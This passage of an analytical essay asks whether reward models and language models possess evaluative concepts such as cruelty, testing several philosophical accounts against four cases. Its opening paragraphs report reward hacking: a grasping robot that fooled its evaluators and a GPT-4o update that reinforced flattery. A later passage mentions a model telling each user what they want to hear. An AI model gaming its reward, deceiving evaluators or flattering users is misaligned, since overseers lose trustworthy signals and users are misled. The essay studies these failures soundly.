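Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and each further doubling, to four rounds and then eight, adds the same amount. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues found that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, with a benefit that shrinks each round.

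Under this reply, the first labels still did not settle the concept. A million more levels with the coin on the right would not have helped the CoinRun agent, and more spoons approaching from the front would not have helped the feeding robot. Somebody had to find a case where the two candidate concepts would lead to different labels. An optimised system is very good at finding such cases, but it finds them by getting them wrong, which does less harm in a simulation than in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

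This is compatible with labels teaching value concepts, since fresh labels are still labels, and children also learn words partly by misusing them and being corrected. But a reward model's success after many rounds is evidence about the whole process, including how people chose the cases, and not about what a learner could have learned from the original examples.

Fixing a reward model with new labels also depends on labellers recognising the mistake. Anyone can see that holding a spoon behind someone's head is not feeding them. But OpenAI's grasping robot fooled its evaluators, so more of their judgements would have reinforced the trick. The user ratings in the GPT-4o update were new labels too, and to the extent that users were rewarding flattery, more ratings would have reinforced it.

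## Whether a learned system possesses an evaluative concept

Suppose a reward model classifies new kinds of case correctly, and its scores stay correct when a system optimises against them. Whether it has the concept of cruelty would still depend on what having a concept requires. Philosophers have proposed several requirements, and a system can meet some of them without meeting others. Four cases help to tell them apart:

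| Case | What happens | Is it cruel? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | A nurse gives a crying child a painful injection against measles | No |
| Taunt | A boy imitates a classmate's stammer in front of the class | Yes |
| Prank | Friends hide a man's phone as a joke, and he misses the hospital's call about his dying father | Only if they knew he was waiting for the call |
| Cull | A farmer kills a flock of sick hens to stop a disease from spreading | People disagree, and the method matters |

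How the requirements apply also depends on the system. A scorer takes a description of an act and outputs one number for how cruel it is. A judge model writes out an argument before its verdict. A general-purpose language model can do this too, and it can generate questions and discussion about cruelty and, with the right tools, take actions. Developers can build a scorer or a judge model from a language model, so the three may differ more in what they can output than in what the network has learned.

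### Sorting cases correctly

On the simplest account, having a concept means applying it correctly. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, starts from roughly this idea but thinks possession plausibly requires more. The best argument for the simple account is that people use this test on one another. A child who calls both a vaccination and a taunt cruel, because somebody cried, doesn't yet have the concept of cruelty. If she later gets hundreds of varied cases right, most people will say she has it.

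A scorer can meet this requirement with some help. Suppose it gives the taunt 2.1, the prank 0.9, the cull 0.4 and the vaccination −1.3. The order is sensible, but comparisons don't supply a cut-off, so someone has to choose one, such as 1.5, using verdicts on individual cases. The cull's 0.4 could also mean that the cull is slightly cruel, that people disagree about it, or that the description leaves out how the hens died. A judge or a language model could explain which it was.

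In Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, each thing is a point in a space whose dimensions are qualities, such as hue and brightness for colours, and similar things are close together. A natural concept is a convex region, which means that anything lying between two members is also a member. The most typical members are near the centre. Researchers can build such a space from people's judgements of similarity, but these are expensive to collect. *Cheaper Spaces* suggests that some ready-made spaces of word meanings approximate them well enough.

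A typical reward model calculates its score as a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the text inside the network. If acts scoring above 1.5 count as "cruel", the cruel region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This region is convex, since a point halfway between acts scoring 1.7 and 2.1 scores 1.9. But it has no centre, because it extends without limit in one direction. People see an ordinary taunt as a typical case of cruelty, but the model only places it some way past the boundary, and a system searching for the highest score would pass over it for higher-scoring points.

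Sorting is also weaker evidence of a concept in a machine than in a child, because a child who can sort cruel acts from kind ones can usually use the concept in many other ways. The talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If so, a model that sorts well may lack the child's other abilities.

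### Inference and new combinations

Many philosophers think that someone who has a concept must also be able to use it to form new thoughts. Gareth Evans called this the generality constraint. It requires that someone who can think that the taunt was cruel and that the cull was necessary can also think that the taunt was necessary and that the cull was cruel, even if she believes neither. The main argument for this requirement is that such abilities do occur together in people, which would be a strange coincidence if people learned each thought separately.

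People also need to use a concept without applying it to anything. For example, someone may reason that if the friends knew about the call, the prank was cruel, but it wasn't cruel, so they didn't know. A scorer can rate the prank and a version in which the friends knew, but a score cannot represent "if" or "not", and the scorer cannot use the verdict on the prank to work out what the friends knew. The network that produces the score might represent more than this, but then the evidence for the concept would have to come from the network, not from its scores.

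Language models combine words fluently, but researchers disagree about how systematic this ability is. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes tests that used artificial data to control what a network had seen. Standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were almost perfect at using known words in familiar grammatical structures but failed almost completely at building new structures. Later researchers traced many of these failures to quirks of the tests, and the networks improved significantly when those quirks were removed.

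On a related view, a concept's meaning is its role in a web of inferences. Calling an act cruel implies that someone suffered and that the person responsible deserves blame. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models can learn such roles from text, since even people can't learn "justice" by having it pointed out to them. Millière and Buckner raise several problems for this view. If every connection contributes to the meaning, a farmer and a campaigner who disagree about culls may not mean the same thing by "cruel". It is also unclear whether statistical connections between words amount to inferences, which can be valid or invalid.

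The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats "concept" as a theoretical term and doubts that it has to have one right definition. A narrow definition might require only free recombination, which many computer systems could achieve. A richer one might also require working memory, control of attention and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Shea recommends stating which abilities one means and what they explain. This is good advice for reward models, because "it has learned the concept of cruelty" could mean that the model will sort new cases well or that it can reason about the prank, and evidence that it can do the first may not be evidence that it can do the second.

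### Responding to the right reasons

A system might get all four cases right for the wrong reasons. If every cruel act in its training data took place at a school, it could call the taunt cruel because it happened in a classroom. On another account, a system has the concept only if its verdicts depend on what makes acts cruel. The best argument for this account is that it distinguishes knowledge from luck, and so explains why we can expect someone with the concept to get the next case right.

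*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) similarly distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026).

The team wants tests that vary one detail at a time. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it is part of planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The tests should also use unfamiliar cases, because models have read the standard dilemmas and commentary on them. They should repeat each question in different formats too, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same question.

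A scorer can do better on this requirement than one might expect, because its scores can reveal what it responds to without words. Suppose its score for the prank rises from 0.9 to 2.3 when the friends know about the call, but hardly changes when the day is different. That is good evidence that it responds to what the friends knew. We would need many such pairs, though, because in any one pair the scorer could be responding to a particular phrase.

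Researchers can also look inside the network. According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites work by Schramowski and colleagues, who found a "moral direction" in language models' representations that matched people's ratings of phrases. This is evidence that the representations carry information about morality in general, but not that the models use it. To test for use in the prank example, researchers could find the internal state that distinguishes "they knew" from "they didn't know", switch it, and check whether the score changes as it should.

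Understanding why something is cruel takes more. Semler uses six abilities listed by the philosopher Alison Hills. For the taunt, the first four are following someone's explanation of why it is cruel, explaining this in one's own words, reaching the verdict from the reasons, and giving the reasons when told the verdict. The other two are reaching the verdict and giving the reasons in similar cases. A scorer can go from reasons to a verdict, both for the taunt and for similar cases. If it rates text in general, it may also be able to pick the best of several explanations. But it cannot write one, so a system that only outputs a score does not fully understand in this sense.

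A judge model can write explanations, but the argument it writes may not have produced its verdict. It might output "cruel" because the scene is set in a classroom, then write a paragraph about humiliation. Researchers could test this by altering the argument partway through, for instance by adding that the classmates had rehearsed the scene together for a play, and checking whether the verdict changes accordingly.

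### What existing tests measure

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Nearly all of them tested verdicts, and far fewer tested anything closer to competence:

| What the evaluation examined | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts | 68 |
| Agreement with a reference answer | 52 |
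| Justifications for verdicts | 33 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Weighing of the morally relevant features | 23 |
| Whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |
| Whether the stated justification really produced the verdict | 0 |

The last row matters most for judges. The row above it matters too, as the cull shows. A sensible person would ask how the farmer killed the hens before calling the cull cruel, but a scorer can't ask questions.

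Snoswell and colleagues also object that almost all the papers used cases in which someone had already picked out the relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the remaining 1%. The description of the taunt has the same fault, because it includes the stammer and the watching class but leaves out everything else that happened in the room.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally did better than non-expert people on ordinary written cases, but several did worse than them when irrelevant details surrounded the important facts. That experiment had only twelve standard cases. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes a follow-up with 1,000 cases, in which irrelevant details and surrounding chat hardly affected which features capable models picked out, though they completely disrupted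 the performance of a model with only half a billion parameters. Lazar concludes that noticing the morally relevant features of written cases "basically seems solved", but allows that the test may be too easy.

The quality of models' arguments is also in dispute. *MoReBench* (2025) examines both what models decide in moral cases and how they reach those decisions, using criteria that philosophers wrote for each case. Lazar reports that the best models met about 60–70% of the weighted criteria. His team noted that nobody knew how people would do on the same task. When the team had models write the criteria instead, the models' criteria scored as high as 89% against the philosophers' versions. Removing ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria also significantly raised the models' original scores.

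May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, whereas Lazar is increasingly confident that they can recognise and understand the reasons in individual cases. They disagree partly about what counts as moral competence. Lazar's results are good evidence that models can identify what matters in a written case and argue sensibly from it. May's definition also requires those considerations to produce the verdict, which even a good list of relevant features doesn't establish.

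### Using a public word

People can have a concept they understand badly. In a well-known example from Tyler Burge, a patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge argues that the patient had the concept of arthritis all along, because he was using a public word and was willing to defer to others about its meaning. If he had been using a private concept instead, he would have been right about that concept, not wrong about arthritis. Similarly, someone who calls a vaccination cruel because it hurts, and takes it back when others object, was mistaken about cruelty rather than talking about something else.

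A scorer doesn't use the word. Its developers may name the output "cruelty", but they could rename it "harshness" without changing the network. They can change its scores by retraining it on corrected labels, but it has no equivalent of the patient's willingness to accept correction.

It isn't clear that a reward model trained to score cruelty can be wrong about it. Millière and Buckner explain that a genuine representation must be able to be incorrect, and that many theories explain error in terms of what a state has the function of tracking. That function may come from the learning process or from the designers' intentions. Suppose tired labellers marked vaccinations as cruel and the model learned to give them high cruelty scores. Those scores are correct if the model's function is to match the labels, which is what training selected for, but mistaken if its function is to track cruelty,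 which is what the designers intended.

Language models use the word "cruel", and they learned it from people who were talking about real cruelty. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can therefore refer to the same things as ours. Saul Kripke, whose theory of names inspired this argument, thought that speakers must intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Jessica Pepp replies that mechanical repetition can pass on reference, as it may with young children. But this makes the requirement for reference very easy to meet. "Cruel" could mean cruel in a model's output even if the model understands the word no better than a printed page does.

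Deference is also more complicated for cruelty than for arthritis, because there are no agreed experts on cruelty. A vet can correct the farmer about whether the hens suffered, but not so easily about whether the cull was cruel. A language model that agreed with each user would tell the farmer that the cull wasn't cruel and the campaigner that it was. This partly resembles deference, but a competent speaker knows when to stand by a judgement.

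### Being moved, and whether that takes consciousness

Value concepts may have a further requirement that "arthritis" lacks. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge an act cruel without being at least slightly against it. The best argument for this view uses the example of an atheist anthropologist who calls acts "blasphemous" but seems only to be reporting other people's values. Similarly, a boy who called the taunt cruel but saw nothing in its cruelty to discourage anyone from doing it would seem to miss the point of the word.

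The usual objection is that people can know what is cruel and not care. Semler notes that psychopaths might understand moral concepts and apply them correctly but lack the motivation to act on them. Defenders of the requirement can reply that psychopaths only use the words as others do. The dispute is hard to settle by studying psychopaths, because both sides can explain the same behaviour.

A cruelty scorer fails the requirement because nothing in it determines whether it is used to discourage cruelty or encourage it. When developers use it to train a chatbot, they normally subtract the cruelty score from the reward, and the chatbot learns to avoid taunts. If they added the score instead, the chatbot would learn to be cruel. Any opposition to cruelty is in the whole training process or in the resulting chatbot. A judge that only supplies verdicts for others to use fails for the same reason.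 A language model that acts can come closer to meeting the requirement, since it might decline to write a taunt because the taunt is cruel. But Snoswell and colleagues warn that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them.

Sorting, inference, responding to reasons and deference, at least as described here, don't require consciousness. Neither does being moved, if that only means that a judgement changes what an agent does. Consciousness is needed if being moved means feeling something, such as revulsion, or if some concepts can be grasped only through experience. Raffaele Rodogno holds a view of the second kind about "morally wrong", which he compares to "red". A blind person with a device that detects the frequency of light could learn most of what follows from something's being red, but would not grasp why colours affect people's moods as they do. Rodogno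 thinks that someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means.

Semler argues that possessing moral concepts doesn't require consciousness:

1. Many concepts that matter in morality, such as equality and democracy, don't seem to involve any particular experience. Others, such as promising, may be richer for someone who has felt let down, but a person can have them without that.
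2. Pain is the hardest case, and even pain has a third-person concept, which people use whenever they think about someone else's pain.
3. A being that had never felt anything could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes behaviour. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like.
4. Nobody possesses every aspect of any concept, and this being would know enough to work out what it ought to do.

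Semler replies to Rodogno that denying that the blind person has the concept of red sets the bar too high. The blind person could also learn how colours affect other people's moods, even if they don't affect her own. Semler adds that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but has no experiences, would use moral concepts just as people do.

The zombie example is the weakest part of the reply, because Rodogno could accept that a zombie would use the word perfectly and still deny that it had the concept. The argument from the third-person concept of pain is more persuasive. The nurse doesn't need to feel the injection to know that it hurts, and the vaccination is acceptable because it protects against measles, which has nothing to do with how the pain feels. "Cruel" may be a harder case than "wrong", since the taunt is bad largely because of how it feels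 to be mocked. Even so, a being could know from people's reports that mockery hurts more in public than in private.

Carissa Véliz objects that people can imagine unfamiliar kinds of suffering only because they have felt some sort of pleasure and pain. Semler answers that having felt mild sadness doesn't let someone understand depression, so basic experience must help less than Véliz thinks. But Semler admits that nobody has found a being with moral understanding but no consciousness, so the claim that one could exist is partly speculative. Semler also doesn't say that any existing AI system possesses moral concepts.

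### Whether language models already "grasp morality in concept"

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, make the bolder claim that existing language models grasp morality "in concept" even before any training on human preferences. In their theory, the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it, such as impartiality and reward for effort. They see values as products of a society's history, full of disagreement, and text as the best record of that history. They hold that a language model grasps morality because it approximates the whole body of text. They argue that preference training narrows this grasp to the values of whoever supplies the labels.

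This goes further than the finding that labels may select a concept learned in pretraining, because it treats the selection as a loss. On this view, a base model can use "cruel" as a farmer would, as a campaigner would, or as people did in past centuries, and a reward model keeps only one of these uses.

Pock and colleagues concede that models may learn from unrepresentative text, and that societies with strong oral traditions leave few traces in written text. They also say that models lack intentionality, a mind's directedness towards something, and so don't give one context priority over another.

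That last concession is more damaging than they suggest. Someone who has to decide about the cull needs to settle on one use of "cruel", and a system that contains every use doesn't provide one. Lazar's team has some evidence on this. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements that differed only in the amount of one feature, and had models choose between each rung and 30 other statements. In a ladder about cruelty, the taunt might last a day, a week or a year. The longer it lasts, the more often a model should prefer a given alternative. The best models scored 70–80% for keeping to the right order, and a base model scored 10%. Base models are also bad at following instructions, so the low score may partly reflect the format of the test.

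A scorer that put the seven rungs in the right order would automatically show this kind of coherence, because the Bradley-Terry formula would order its preferences for the rungs over any other statement in the same way. Coherence is therefore informative about a language model, which could easily give inconsistent answers, but it is weak evidence about whether a scorer has a concept.

The theory also makes a concept easy to possess. If a concept is only a pattern of connections between signs, then anything that reproduces the pattern has the concept, even if it cannot apply "cruel" to an act that nobody has described. McDowell would add that having a record of how insiders talk is not the same as seeing what they see in the cases. Pock and colleagues could reply that a model that extends the talk correctly to new cases does all that we ask of people, which brings the argument back to sorting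 cases and giving reasons.

### Whether possession matters if the behaviour is right

One view is that a learned system doesn't possess evaluative concepts, and that this matters little in practice. People rightly trust a smoke alarm, which has no concept of fire, because it goes off when there is smoke. Similarly, if a scorer kept a chatbot from ever taunting anyone, the people it protected would lose nothing by its lacking a concept of cruelty. Developers can measure a scorer's errors, but they can't measure whether it possesses a concept until philosophers agree on what possession is. And if possessing a concept doesn't require being moved by it, a system could possess the concept of cruelty and still behave cruelly.

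People who give the opposite answer usually start by questioning whether anyone can know that the system's behaviour is right, since developers only observe it on the cases they have tried. Haas and colleagues argue that moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale. Lazar makes a similar argument about AI agents, which will face far more situations than anyone can write rules for. A system that calls the taunt cruel because it humiliates someone should also recognise that a humiliating video is cruel, whereas one that relies on the classroom setting will not.

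A mismatch of concepts can also cause errors before any new case arises. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* shows that a system that infers people's values from their behaviour can get those values badly wrong if it ignores the concepts they used to understand the situation. If a labeller marked the prank as cruel because she assumed that the friends knew about the call, a system that missed her assumption could conclude that she considers all harmful accidents cruel.

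These are arguments for caring about possession as a guide to behaviour, so they would no longer apply if the behaviour were guaranteed. They also support some accounts of possession much more than others. Responding to the right reasons is a good sign that a system will handle new cases, and accepting correction makes its mistakes easier to fix. If a system already responded to reasons and acted on them, it is much less clear that knowing whether it also felt revulsion would improve predictions about it.

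There is another reason to care whether a scorer has the concept, even if it behaves perfectly. Snoswell and colleagues point out that people who disagree show respect by justifying themselves to one another. If inspectors used a scorer to decide which farmers to prosecute for cruelty, a farmer could fairly ask what was cruel about the cull, and a score of 1.7 would not answer the question. The scorer wouldn't have to give the reason itself, as long as a person who understood cruelty reviewed the case and could overrule the score.
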